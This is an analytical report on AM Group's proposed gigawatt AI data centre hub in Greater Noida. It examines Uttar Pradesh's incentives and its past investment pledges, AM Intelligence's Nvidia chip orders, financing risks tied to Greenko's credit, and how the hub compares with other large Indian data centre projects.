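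Opposition members of parliament objected to giving foreign companies a tax holiday. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, replied that it came with "structural conditionalities", according to MyInd's *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage* (2026). How much revenue India gives up depends on how many of these companies would have come without the tax holiday and paid the tax, and that number is very hard to estimate.

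### From pledges to running data centres

Uttar Pradesh first reports the investment pledged at its summits, then the projects launched at groundbreaking ceremonies. It announced about ₹4.3 trillion of pledges in 2018 and launched roughly ₹2 trillion of projects, nearly half that amount, at three ceremonies over the next four years. The 2023 summit brought about ₹33.5 trillion of pledges, and a ceremony in February 2024 covered projects that the state valued at about ₹10 trillion, or about 30 per cent of the 2023 pledges. Not every project came from the preceding summit, however. These are all official totals, and a groundbreaking ceremony does not show that a project was completed.

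The data centre figures are more useful because they include capacity in operation. UPLC counts 29 memoranda worth ₹1.36 trillion. It puts investment "attracted" as of June 2025 at ₹213 billion, about a sixth as much. The projects receiving that investment have a planned capacity of 644 MW, of which 133 MW was running by then.

The record looks much better by number of projects, because UPLC counts a project as commercialised once part of it is open. It reports seven of eight as commercialised. The largest, by the Hiranandani group, had 28 of its planned 250 MW in operation, and SKVR Software had 16 of 120 MW. Adani had done better at one of its two sites, with 35 of 50 MW.

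An earlier official summary, UPLC's *UP Data Center Policy 2021*, listed 25 memoranda worth ₹1.03 trillion, alongside roughly ₹200 billion of investment and 650 MW of capacity. Between the two counts, the value of the memoranda rose by almost a third, while the investment and capacity behind them barely changed. The old policy's targets were 900 MW and ₹300 billion, according to Business Standard's *Uttar Pradesh Data Centre Policy, 2021* (2026). The state reached only about 70 per cent of each, even counting capacity not yet built.

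The sample is small, and some of the unfinished projects are still growing. Operators usually open large sites in stages as they find customers, so 28 MW out of 250 is not necessarily a failure. But AM Group plans to build a gigawatt in four years, which is more than seven times the total capacity the state had running under the old policy.

### The Puch AI memorandum

In March 2026 Invest UP signed a memorandum with Puch AI, a start-up about a year old, and rejected it three days later. Adityanath, the chief minister, had announced the ₹250 billion agreement on 23 March. It covered AI parks, large data centres and an AI university. Critics asked how a small company with no known outside funding could raise that much, according to The Wire's *Why the Uttar Pradesh CM Backtracked*. Some cited annual revenue of less than ₹5 million. Siddharth Bhatia, a co-founder, said that this figure belonged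 to a different company with a similar name and that Puch AI was well funded.

The next day Adityanath wrote that a memorandum comes before the state's detailed checks and is "non-binding on the State Government". Vijay Kiran Anand, Invest UP's chief executive, said Puch AI had submitted its proposal on a Friday and signed the memorandum the following Monday. Invest UP gave the company three days to produce documents and cancelled the memorandum on 26 March, citing a "lack of net worth and credible financial linkages", according to NDTV's *Uttar Pradesh Government Cancels Rs 25,000 Crore MoU With Puch AI* (2026).

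AM Group is a much stronger candidate than Puch AI. Its founders built a large power company, its ammonia business has signed customers and lenders, and YEIDA gave it a letter of intent within a month of Davos. But the Puch AI case shows that Invest UP's signature doesn't mean anyone has checked whether a company can pay. AM Group's project is almost nine times as large as Puch AI's proposal, and Invest UP has not published a review of its finances. Adityanath's statement was about Invest UP's memoranda in general, so it also applies to the Davos memorandum.

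### Jobs, revenue and resources

The state expects the hub to attract foreign investment, create "thousands" of skilled jobs and support local companies in software, hardware and cooling. Rahul M adds that the hub would give Indian developers access to the latest chips. That access could be valuable if AM Group reserves capacity for them at a price they can afford, but the company has not announced how much it would set aside.

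The best available comparison for jobs is the AM AI Factory project in Visakhapatnam. Its approval mentions up to 1,000 jobs for 512 MW, according to Business Standard, or about two per megawatt. At that rate, the full gigawatt in Greater Noida would employ nearly 2,000 people and the first 350 MW about 700. "Thousands" would slightly overstate the number of permanent staff, although construction could employ several thousand people for a few years.

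Official job estimates for other projects are far higher. Construction World's *UP to develop 4 data centre parks under Data Center Policy 2021* reports that four parks the state approved under the old policy were to employ about 4,000 people "directly or indirectly" for ₹160 billion, or one job for every ₹40 million. Organiser's *Uttar Pradesh* (2026), an article in a weekly close to the state's ruling party, gives a target of more than 50,000 jobs for the new policy's ₹2 trillion, which is the same ratio.

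Officials may therefore have estimated jobs from the size of the investment instead of counting posts. The policy itself contains no jobs target, and Poonawalla and Rattani (2026), who support it, describe the 50,000 jobs as indirect in *UP redraws India’s innovation map*. The same ratio would give AM Group's hub 55,000 jobs. This is not believable because the project would spend most of its money on imported chips, and an expensive GPU needs no more technicians than a cheap one. With 2,000 permanent staff, the hub would create one job for every ₹1.1 billion (about $12.5 million) invested.

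Other uses of the land might employ more people. In October the cabinet approved a robotics park on about 70 acres in Greater Noida, with more than 100,000 direct and indirect jobs expected, according to IANS's *UP govt to create robotics park in Greater Noida* (2026). That is more than 1,400 jobs an acre, which is also hard to believe. But even a tenth of that would be about twenty times as many jobs per acre as at AM Group's 289-acre hub.

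Whether the jobs are worth the cost to the state depends mostly on the custom package. The one-off standard subsidies would cost about ₹5 million ($60,000) per permanent job, which is not extravagant for skilled work. A custom package worth 5 per cent of the project's cost would be ₹110 billion, or about ₹55 million per job. The state would recover some of this through land payments, electricity duty and taxes on local spending. It would collect little sales tax on computing sold abroad, because India does not charge goods and services tax on exports.

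Uttar Pradesh also has to compete with other Indian states. Karnataka offers a full electricity duty exemption for five years and refunds part of the cost of green power, according to the International Bar Association's *Green data centres in India*. S&P Global ranked Telangana's data centre policy first in India and put Uttar Pradesh among the leaders, according to the Free Press Journal's *Telangana Leads India’s Data Centre Policy Rankings* (2026). AM Group's founders have plans in several states, so they can use one state's offer to seek a better one from another.

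Greater Noida has good network connections and is close to customers, but land, power and water are under pressure near Delhi. Ramesh Sharma, who strongly supports the new policy, calls this a "trilemma" in *Beyond IT parks* (2026) and welcomes the policy's larger incentives for poorer regions. The land subsidy in those regions is 50 per cent, twice the rate in Greater Noida. Sonbhadra, where Greenko plans its UP01 plant, is one of the eligible districts. A site there would suit AI training but would be less convenient for serving customers around Delhi.

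The policy requires YEIDA to assess whether enough water is available before allotting land, and to arrange a continuous supply before the state issues a letter of comfort. Data centres are also expected to use water-efficient cooling and treated wastewater, but the policy sets no limit on how much water they may use.

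## AM Intelligence: chip orders, other sites, finance and customers

The founders of AM Group began buying AI chips through AM Intelligence in August 2026, seven months after Davos. By October, AM Intelligence had ordered about 29,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Hyderabad, Malaysia and a second Indian site that it has not named. The orders make the founders' AI plans more credible, but the new sites could compete with the Uttar Pradesh hub for money and chips.

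### How the companies are related

AM Group describes AM AI Labs, which received the letter of intent for the land, as its affiliate. AM Intelligence calls itself a platform set up by the promoters (the Indian term for a company's founders or controlling owners) of Greenko. Chalamalasetty chairs both AM Group and AM Intelligence, and Kolli speaks to the press about AM Intelligence's plans. The two companies have much the same business plan and seek the same kinds of customers.

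The legal tie between AM Group and AM Intelligence is less certain. Business Standard's *Data centre firm AM Intelligence orders 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin systems* (2026), a Bloomberg story, places AM Intelligence in "the group that owns" Greenko. That wording is loose, because GIC, not the founders, holds the majority of Greenko. In their announcements, neither company gives a shareholding that links them or explains whether AM Intelligence owns AM AI Labs, has taken over its work or is a separate sister company.

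The ownership of AM AI Factory (Vizag), the company behind the Visakhapatnam project, is also unconfirmed. Its name and its location in Greenko's main state for pumped storage suggest that it has the same founders, but Business Standard's report of the state's approval does not name an owner.

AM Intelligence has ordered chips but has no known land in Uttar Pradesh. The letter of intent for land there is with AM AI Labs, which has no known chips. Because a contract binds only the company that signs it, AM Intelligence's orders do not commit anyone to build in Greater Noida unless one company guarantees the other's obligations.

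### The orders and the Visakhapatnam approval

On 22 August 2026 the government of Andhra Pradesh approved AM AI Factory's 512 MW data centre at Amanam, a village in Visakhapatnam district. The company has until late December 2028 to build it. According to Business Standard, the state will help with power infrastructure and water, and exempt the project from stamp duty and electricity duty. AM Group has no comparable published approval in Uttar Pradesh, where it may have to pay electricity duty for the hub.

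Three days later AM Intelligence announced a binding order for 9,000 GPUs, enough to fill 125 racks. They are due to arrive at its first data centre, in Hyderabad, in the first quarter of 2027. Bloomberg described the order as 9,000 "systems", which makes it sound much larger. If each system were a rack, the order would be for 648,000 GPUs, more than AM Group plans for the whole Uttar Pradesh hub.

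AM Intelligence announced two more binding orders on 5 October, totalling 20,000 GPUs and about 70 MW. They are due in the second quarter of 2027, according to *AM Intelligence擴大在印度和馬來西亞的NVIDIA Vera Rubin人工智慧工廠規模* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's release carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). The company has committed $6 billion to the first 100 MW. It also plans to add 300 MW within 15 months, by about January 2028, for more than $20 billion, but it announced no chip orders for that capacity.

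| Site | Company | Capacity | Latest known step | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad | AM Intelligence | 30 MW | Binding order for 9,000 GPUs | Chips in early 2027 |
| Malaysia and a second Indian site | AM Intelligence | About 70 MW | Binding orders for 20,000 GPUs | Chips by mid-2027 |
| Further sites, not named | AM Intelligence | 300 MW | Plan announced | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Visakhapatnam | AM AI Factory (Vizag) | 512 MW | State approval | December 2028 |
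| Greater Noida, first two phases | AM AI Labs | 350 MW | Letter of intent for land | 2028 |

A binding order is a much stronger commitment than a memorandum because the buyer normally pays a deposit and owes compensation if it withdraws. AM Intelligence has not published the terms of its orders. Vishal Dhupar, Nvidia's managing director for South Asia, endorsed the expansion in the October release, which is good evidence that the orders are real. The chips still need a finished building with power and liquid cooling, and AM Intelligence has not said how far construction has progressed at any of the sites.

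The second Indian site is unlikely to be AM Group's land in Greater Noida, because the chips are due by mid-2027, about when AM AI Labs could sign a lease if YEIDA allotted the land in January. AM Intelligence could put the chips in another company's building nearby, but that would not be a phase of the hub.

### Two separate gigawatts

AM Group and AM Intelligence each have a one-gigawatt target, but AM Group's is for a single hub in Uttar Pradesh. AM Intelligence said in August that it would spread its gigawatt across India, the United States, Finland and Malaysia, according to Entrepreneur India. The October release gives the same target but lists "Europe" instead of Finland. Neither announcement mentions Uttar Pradesh.

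AM Intelligence's 1 GW target could include the first 350 MW of the Uttar Pradesh hub, but not the full 1 GW, because that would leave no capacity for Hyderabad, Malaysia or other sites. The company has plans for about 400 MW by early 2028, which leaves about 600 MW of its target without a named site or date.

The hub could also be part of a larger programme. AM Intelligence wants to develop 5 GW of "powered AI data centres" in India, the United States and Europe by 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin System*. The company describes the one gigawatt as "Compute-as-a-Service", meaning it rents out the use of chips. It may intend to own the chips in one gigawatt and provide buildings and electricity for tenants' chips in the other four. If so, Greater Noida and Visakhapatnam would together account for about 1.5 GW of the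 5 GW. AM Intelligence has not explained the division, and the arrangement would conflict with AM Group's promise in February to own every layer of the hub.

### Are the other sites replacing the hub?

The smaller sites could come first, since AM Intelligence's current plans run to early 2028 and AM Group promised its first capacity in Greater Noida by the end of that year. Starting with 30 MW would be sensible for a company new to data centres. It also has no reason to order chips now for a building that will open in 2028, since they would lose value in storage. AM Group has not withdrawn from the project, and there has been no report of YEIDA cancelling the letter of intent.

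The hub's absence from the later announcements is only weak evidence against it, because a different company holds the letter of intent. Still, it is odd that AM Intelligence listed its locations twice without mentioning what would be the founders' largest data centre.

Visakhapatnam is a more serious rival to the Uttar Pradesh hub than Hyderabad or Malaysia. It is large enough to replace the hub's first two phases, is due in the same year, and has formal approval with a deadline and tax exemptions. Greenko's only working pumped storage plant is in the same state. If the founders have the money and customers for only one large Indian site by 2028, Visakhapatnam looks better prepared, although its reported investment probably excludes the chips.

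Money is the other reason to doubt that every site will go ahead on time. AM Intelligence's first 400 MW would cost more than $26 billion, more than the $25 billion AM Group budgeted for the full gigawatt in Uttar Pradesh. With about $3.6 billion for Visakhapatnam, the three plans total roughly $55 billion, not counting the ammonia and aluminium projects. The plans may overlap, which would lower the total.

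On the evidence so far, the other sites have moved ahead of the hub without formally replacing it. A delay or a much smaller first phase seems more likely than a cancellation, because AM Group gives up little by keeping the letter of intent. A land allotment, grid application or chip order for Greater Noida would be good evidence that the founders still mean to build there.

### Services, from whole clusters to tokens

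AM Group plans to sell services ranging from blocks of hardware to tokens, and the type of service affects who bears the risk. The largest customers rent whole clusters of thousands of GPUs for several years and run their own software on them. They usually pay for the reserved chips whether or not they use them, so the operator's main duty is to keep the machines working.

Smaller customers want shorter rentals and more help. AM Group says AM AI Labs has built software that sets up machines, divides them among users, secures them and sends each job to the most suitable type of chip. Good scheduling keeps more of the chips busy, but the operator still loses income when it has too few customers.

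To sell tokens, the company would have to run a model itself. Running it efficiently and on cheap electricity would increase the margin on every token. But the company would bear the risk of falling prices, idle chips and customers leaving for a better model. Any company with similar chips could offer the same freely available models, so competition on price would be severe.

The Hyderabad site suits both cluster rental and token sales. AM Intelligence plans to link its servers using RDMA over Converged Ethernet, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the main processor in each transfer. This speeds up the exchange of results during training. The company expects about 450 exaflops from the 9,000 GPUs, or 50 petaflops each (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Those figures are for a format that stores most numbers in four bits. That precision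 is often enough for serving a model, but training usually needs more, so the cluster would run considerably slower than 450 exaflops when training.

### An unnamed American customer

AM Intelligence has one reported customer. Kolli told Bloomberg in August that an American company had already bought the initial capacity, but he would not name the company because of a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Taipei Times. He did not give the contract's price or length, so it is impossible to tell how much of the cost the contract will cover. Neither AM Group nor AM Intelligence has named a customer for Greater Noida.

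Such secrecy is common, but some competitors have been more open. Gonzales (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* that OpenAI signed a multiyear agreement for dedicated capacity at two planned data centres in Malaysia, where the Australian company Firmus will use the same Vera Rubin systems. In Greater Noida itself, Yotta announced a four-year contract with Nvidia worth over $1 billion about six months before its cluster was due to open.

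Kolli said customers were "hunting desperately" for computing and could use Indian data centres from the United States with a delay of about 300 milliseconds. That delay would be noticeable in a spoken conversation, but it hardly matters for training or for a written answer that takes several seconds to produce. Distance is therefore not a serious obstacle to much of the work AM Intelligence wants, and Greater Noida could also serve American customers.

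The first sale also seems to be of capacity rather than tokens. AM Group's February statement emphasised cheap tokens and India's own large demand for them, but its founders' first known deal gives a foreign company the use of chips. Selling capacity is safer for a new operator and easier to finance.

### Raising the money

AM Intelligence plans to pay for its sites with a mix of debt and equity. Equity is money from the owners or new shareholders, who take the first losses and receive what is left after lenders are paid. Lenders usually want the owners to put in a substantial share. If that share were 30 per cent, the first 100 MW would need $1.8 billion of equity, all 400 MW would need about $7.8 billion, and AM Group's $25 billion plan would need $7.5 billion.

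To raise debt, a developer often sets up a separate company to own one site and borrow against it. The lenders can seize the chips if that company fails to pay, but chips are poor security because each new generation lowers their resale value. Lenders therefore also take a claim on the payments customers have promised. If the customer is financially strong, the lenders are in effect relying on its credit instead of the developer's.

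A chip or server maker can also let the buyer pay over time, which helps the maker sell more equipment but leaves it with losses if the buyer fails. Under a lease, a finance company buys the chips and rents them to the operator, which needs less cash at the start but usually pays more overall. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) described a $500 billion capital initiative and Nvidia's argument that investors should treat computing as infrastructure. AM Intelligence has not said whether it will use finance from Nvidia or lease any of its chips.

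Banks have lent large sums to new companies in this business. *Zankore lands $3.1bn syndicated loan for AI infrastructure buildout* (Tjaardstra, 2026) reports that Citi, ING and three other banks lent $3.1 billion to Zankore, a new firm building an Nvidia-based cloud in Indonesia. A loan of that size would cover about half the cost of AM Intelligence's first 100 MW.

Kolli defends the company's finances by arguing that a data centre starts earning soon after the money is spent. According to 张, in *印度AI公司订购9000台英伟达Vera Rubin，成为亚洲首批买家之一*, he also said the group could rely partly on its own balance sheet and had experience raising money in the bond market. He is right that chips can bring in income within months, whereas a pumped storage plant takes years to build. But chips have to repay their cost within a few years, while the plant lasts for decades.

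The next 300 MW would be very hard to finance. Spending $20 billion in 15 months means about $1.3 billion a month, slightly more than Greenko's committed spending for a whole year. AM Intelligence named no lender or outside investor in its October release.

### Why lenders want customers first

By a rough calculation, if AM Intelligence borrowed $4.2 billion of the $6 billion for the first 100 MW at 10 per cent interest and repaid it in equal yearly amounts over five years, it would owe about $1.1 billion a year. Its 29,000 GPUs can supply 254 million hours of work a year, so repaying the loan from rentals would require each GPU to earn about $4.40 an hour, day and night, before any other expenses.

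If the company rented out every chip at an assumed $6.50 an hour, it would take in $1.65 billion a year. After an assumed $150 million of running costs, it would have $1.5 billion left, or about 1.35 times its debt payments. If the rental price fell by a third, revenue would drop to $1.1 billion, leaving the company about $160 million a year short of its debt payments. A fall of that size is plausible if the next generation of chips improves on Vera Rubin's computing per dollar as much as Vera Rubin did on Blackwell's.

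A five-year contract at a fixed price would leave the customer with that risk. Lenders would want the customer to pay for reserved capacity even if it stood idle, and they would check that the customer was likely to survive for five years. They would also examine the construction schedule, because customers can often cancel if a site opens too late. Large projects are hard to start because lenders want a customer, while customers want to see land, power and money before they sign.

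Kolli says energy prices "play a huge part" in the economics of tokens, but in this example cutting the interest rate by two percentage points would save more than the electricity bill. Electricity for a constant 100 MW would cost about $48 million a year at 5.5 US cents a kilowatt-hour, while borrowing at 8 per cent instead of 10 would save $56 million a year.

### Greenko's weak credit

Greenko is poorly placed to provide that cheaper borrowing. The recent downgrades left it at BB- with Fitch and Ba3 with Moody's, both three steps below investment grade, which many pension funds and insurers require. CareEdge gives an A rating to Greenko Energies, a holding company in the group, but on a separate Indian scale, where an A still implies a fairly low risk of default.

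Fitch expected Greenko's operating earnings to be only 0.9 times its net interest costs in the financial year 2026, according to BondbloX, which is too little to pay the interest, let alone repay debt or build data centres. Fitch forecast that the ratio would rise to 1.4 in 2027, provided that Pinnapuram, its solar plants and part of the damaged Sikkim hydropower plant started contributing. Moody's expected Greenko's yearly cash flow from operations to be less than 2 per cent of its net debt, BondbloX reported.

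A parent company can help a weaker subsidiary borrow by guaranteeing its debts. Greenko Energies has done this for the wind farm company at Pinnapuram, and CareEdge Ratings based its rating of that company's loans on Greenko Energies' credit. Neither Greenko nor AM Intelligence has announced a similar guarantee for the data centres. A guarantee from Greenko would add to its obligations while it is trying to reduce its debt. GIC would have reason to object, since it owns most of Greenko but has no announced stake in AM Intelligence.

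Still, Greenko can raise money abroad. It replaced $435 million of bonds with foreign loans, some of them in yen, according to GreenTech Lead's *Fitch Ratings*. Fitch also regards GIC's ownership as a major support for Greenko's credit. Both points support Kolli's claim to financial experience, but AM Intelligence's first 100 MW will cost nearly fourteen times the amount refinanced.

A contract with a much stronger company would be the best way round Greenko's weakness, and the unnamed American customer may provide one. An American buyer paying in dollars, unlike Indian customers paying in rupees, would also reduce the currency risk, because AM Intelligence has to buy its chips in dollars.

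### Lending after the fall in AI shares

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make raising equity more expensive and may lead customers to delay long contracts.

There is no clear evidence yet that the fall has stopped banks from lending to Indian data centres. In early November the developer AdaniConneX was in talks to raise about $1.5 billion of foreign finance, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports AdaniConneX Seeks About $1.5 Billion for Data-Center Growth* (2026). But the loan had not been completed, and AdaniConneX already runs data centres.

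Lenders seem to be choosing projects more carefully. Asthana (2026), in *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite*, reported that lenders were giving most weight to electricity supply, readiness to build and the quality of tenants' commitments. The Greater Noida hub would do badly on all three, since it has no known grid connection, lease or customer, while Hyderabad at least has a buyer.

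Two weeks earlier, in *AI credit boom shifts focus to infrastructure bottlenecks*, Asthana (2026) listed permits, outdated technology and a lender's place in the order of repayment among the main risks. At an industry meeting in late November, Indian operators named power transmission, changing AI workloads and suitable finance as the main limits on growth, according to VCCircle's *Data centre capacity hinges on power transmission, financing* (2026).

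Greenko could find it harder to borrow if markets get worse. Fitch warned that volatile markets and higher interest margins on dollar debt could leave Indian renewable companies with fewer chances to issue bonds, especially holding companies that depend on foreign investors. It did not consider this the most likely outcome.

### US export rules

AM Intelligence's orders also depend on American law, which controls sales of advanced AI chips, even those made outside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales to most countries, including India and Malaysia. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to comply.

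That left India under the older system, which generally let an Indian-owned company buy such chips without a US licence. A company with its headquarters or parent in China needed a licence even for a data centre in India. Those were the rules in 2025, but the US government has rewritten its chip rules several times since 2022, and the Hyderabad chips will ship under whatever rules apply in 2027. A late licence would be expensive because AM Intelligence would owe interest on its loans before it had any income from the chips.

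The Malaysian site may face more political risk than the Indian ones. In November 2026 an Nvidia GB300 rack, from the generation before Vera Rubin, turned up in Shanghai. Its maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how it reached China. Cases like this give the US government a reason to demand stricter checks on buyers in Malaysia, and perhaps elsewhere in Asia.

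The Greater Noida hub would be exposed to rule changes for longer, because AM Group would be buying chips until about 2030. The withdrawn rule, for example, would have limited a country like India to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, over roughly three years, unless a buyer won special approval. AM Group plans to install ten times that number of chips at one site, each far more powerful than an H100.

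## How far India's other large data centre projects have got

Of the five other Indian projects compared here, only Google's hub in Visakhapatnam has a confirmed start of construction. AM Group's hub in Greater Noida is less advanced than most of them. It has a letter of intent for land, while three of the others have land or state approval and a fourth has a customer.

### What a gigawatt would add

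India had about 1.9 GW of data centre capacity in the financial year that ended in March 2026, according to KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026). That is more than double the 778 MW KPMG counted three years earlier. A 1 GW campus would increase the 2026 total by 53 per cent. AM Group's first 350 MW would nearly match the 400 MW that India added in the latest year.

About 90 per cent of India's data centre capacity is in Mumbai, Chennai, Bengaluru and the region around Delhi. KPMG does not give Delhi's share, but ICRA puts Mumbai's at about half. That leaves roughly 40 per cent, or 760 MW, for the other three, so AM Group's 1 GW hub would be larger than all their data centres combined. The estimate is rough because the two firms count capacity differently. For the 2025 financial year, ICRA put the national total at 1,250 MW and KPMG put it at 1,500 MW.

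The data centres now opening near the site are far smaller, like STTGDC's 22 MW one in Noida.

### Six projects side by side

| | Google, Visakhapatnam | TCS HyperVault, Hyderabad | Reliance for Meta, Jamnagar | Adani, Odisha | AirTrunk, Andhra Pradesh | AM Group, Greater Noida |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 GW | Up to 1 GW | 168 MW | 1 GW | Up to 1.8 GW, two campuses | 1 GW |
| Stated cost | $15 billion (₹1.4 trillion) | Up to ₹0.7 trillion | Not stated | ₹1.04 trillion | ₹1.03 trillion | $25 billion (₹2.2 trillion) |
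| Land | 480 acres allotted | 264 acres secured | Not stated | About 250 acres earmarked | Not stated | Letter of intent for 289 acres |
| State approval | Yes, with incentives | State support, no order reported | Not stated | Yes, September 2026 | Project report submitted | Memorandum only |
| Committed money | Google's own | $2 billion of equity for the whole business | Not stated | None reported | None reported for these sites | None reported |
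| Named customer | Google itself | None for this campus | Meta | None | None | None |
| Construction | Began April 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Opening | First phase in 2028 | Not stated | By June 2028 | Not stated | Not stated | 350 MW in 2028, the rest by 2030 |

AM Group's budget is the largest in the table, although AirTrunk plans almost twice as much capacity. The main reason is probably that AM Group's figure includes chips and most of the others do not.

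Indian officials and journalists do not seem to rank AM Group's hub by its announced value. Business Standard's *Adani firm gets approval for ₹1.04 trillion Odisha data centre park* (2026) quotes official sources who call the Odisha park the second-biggest data centre investment proposed by an Indian conglomerate, after a ₹1.08 trillion Reliance project in Andhra Pradesh. The article also describes Google's project as the largest announced in the country. At ₹2.2 trillion, AM Group's hub would be larger than all three. The sources may have overlooked it or may not consider AM Group a conglomerate.

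The state says AM Group's 289 acres could hold the whole gigawatt, at 3.5 MW an acre. HyperVault plans 3.8 MW an acre and Adani about 4, so this density is normal for a new Indian campus, and AM Group may not need more land.

### Google in Visakhapatnam

Google announced its 1-gigawatt AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025 and broke ground in April 2026. Alexander Smith, who works on Google's infrastructure in the Asia-Pacific region, said in an August interview that the first phase would take another 24 to 30 months (Deshmukh, 2026, *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*). That would be between August 2028 and February 2029, though Smith also expected it to be running by the end of 2028. N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, has promised to open it on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). His date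 is at the start of Google's range, so a delay of a few months would not be surprising.

Google will be its own main customer. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* that the hub is to run Search, Gemini, Maps and YouTube, and to serve outside cloud customers. Google can therefore start building without persuading a lender that someone will rent the space.

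The size of the project is uncertain. Telangana Today reports that the state allotted 480 acres to Adani Infra, Google's partner, for a 1 GW centre. *Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam*, by the campaign group Stop Dirty Data Centers, lists three Google–Adani sites with a combined 2.5 GW on about 607 acres. Google does not publish the power capacity of individual sites, so neither power figure can be checked against its own data.

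Residents have protested, and activists want a moratorium on new data centres throughout Andhra Pradesh. The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026), an AFP report, says Google chose air cooling after its own assessment found pressure on the local watershed. Google says it pays the full cost of any power upgrades its centres need. AM Group has yet to explain how it would handle water or the cost of power upgrades in Greater Noida.

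### HyperVault, the other plan from Davos

HyperVault is a subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest Indian IT services company. Its Hyderabad campus is a good comparison for AM Group's hub because both date back to Davos in January 2026. Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, met the Tata group's chairman there, and the two sides developed the campus project afterwards, according to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026).

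AM Group was ahead at first, with a letter of intent about three weeks after Davos. The News Minute's *'This decade is one of AI'* reported that HyperVault had secured 264 acres by September. AM Group had announced nothing further about its land by then. "Secured" could mean anything from an allotment to a signed lease, so HyperVault may be only one or two steps ahead.

AM Group has not named an investor, while HyperVault is getting $1 billion from TPG, an American private equity firm, according to DQIndia's *TCS secures 1Bn deal from TPG to scale HyperVault AI data centres*. With TCS's contribution, HyperVault has $2 billion of equity towards a $6.5 billion plan for 1 GW, according to Telangana Today's *Hyderabad in spotlight as TCS, TPG launch mega AI Data Centre venture*. That is about 31 per cent, close to the share lenders often expect owners to provide. The money is for all of HyperVault's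 sites, so it does not guarantee the Hyderabad campus.

HyperVault has also promised less than AM Group, which has promised the full gigawatt by 2030. HyperVault will build in phases as it finds customers, so its gigawatt is an upper limit.

### Jamnagar, Odisha and AirTrunk

The Jamnagar project in Gujarat is the smallest in the table and one of the firmest. Reliance, India's largest private company, will design, build and run a 168 MW centre for Meta, which will lease capacity there. In *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026), Reliance Industries promised to deliver the centre within two years of June 2026, with an option to expand. The centre is to run on renewable power and use desalinated seawater for cooling.

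Reliance is also building its own computing capacity at Jamnagar. In June it expected to open the first 120 MW by the end of 2026, according to Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). Reliance would then have a working AI site about two years before AM Group's first phase opens, and it is seeking some of the same "sovereign AI" customers.

A state committee led by the chief minister has approved Adani's Odisha park, and the government has set aside land for it at Naraj. The park was one of 27 projects that Odisha cleared at about the same time. Approval does not commit Adani to a schedule, and nobody has announced a customer or an opening date.

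AirTrunk, an Australian data centre company majority-owned by the American investment firm Blackstone, is at an earlier stage. In November it submitted a detailed project report to Andhra Pradesh for its two campuses, according to Business Today's *Blackstone backed AirTrunk plans ₹1.03 lakh crore investment in Andhra Pradesh* (2026). Unlike AM Group, it has data centre experience. AirTrunk reports more than 3 GW of operating and planned capacity on 20 campuses in six markets, including about 600 MW of planned Indian capacity it gained by buying Lumina CloudInfra.

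### How long construction takes

The schedules of the two projects with customers help in judging AM Group's 2028 date. Google expects to take 28 to 34 months from breaking ground to finishing its first phase. Reliance allowed two years for 168 MW, less than half of AM Group's first 350 MW.

At Reliance's two-year pace, AM Group would have to start building by the end of 2026 to open by December 2028. If it signed a lease in June 2027, about the earliest likely date, it would open in mid-2029 at Reliance's pace, or between October 2029 and April 2030 at Google's.

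AM Group would have to build faster than both Google and Reliance on its first attempt at a large data centre. It could do so, since Google's project includes laying submarine cables and Reliance's two years may include design work and some margin for delay. AM Group could also open its 150 MW phase first.

### What the projects that advanced have in common

Google's and Meta's projects are the only ones in the table with a named user, and both have an opening date. A company that knows who will use a building, and to what specification, can order equipment early and commit to a schedule. AM Group is the only other developer in the table with an opening date, and it has not named a customer.

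Two cases are not much evidence, however, and developers don't need a customer for the early steps. HyperVault got its land and Adani got its approval without naming a customer for those sites. AM AI Factory did the same in Visakhapatnam, according to Business Standard. Approval seems fairly easy to get in the states that want these projects most.

Richer parent companies may also explain part of the gap between the other five projects and AM Group's. Google, Tata, Reliance, Adani and Blackstone can all put billions of dollars into a project before it earns anything, whereas Greenko has a weak credit rating. Money alone does not explain why some of the five are further along than others, since the three with no opening date are also well funded.

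The sample is also biased towards projects that stayed in the news, so a plan dropped without publicity in 2025 would not be in the table. The projects also started at different times. Google announced its project fourteen months ago, while Adani's was approved little more than two months ago.

A fairer test would follow every large project announced in one period. It would include Digital Connexion, a joint venture of Reliance, Brookfield and Digital Realty. According to ThePrint's *Digital Connexion to invest USD 11 bn by 2030* (2025), the venture promised 1 GW on 400 acres in Visakhapatnam for $11 billion by 2030. If well-funded projects like that one stalled for lack of tenants, the case that customers matter most would be much stronger.

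For now, Yotta's early contract with Nvidia and lenders' interest in tenants' commitments provide some support for this beyond the table. Outsiders would therefore learn more about AM Group's hub from a named customer than from another state approval.

### Competition between states

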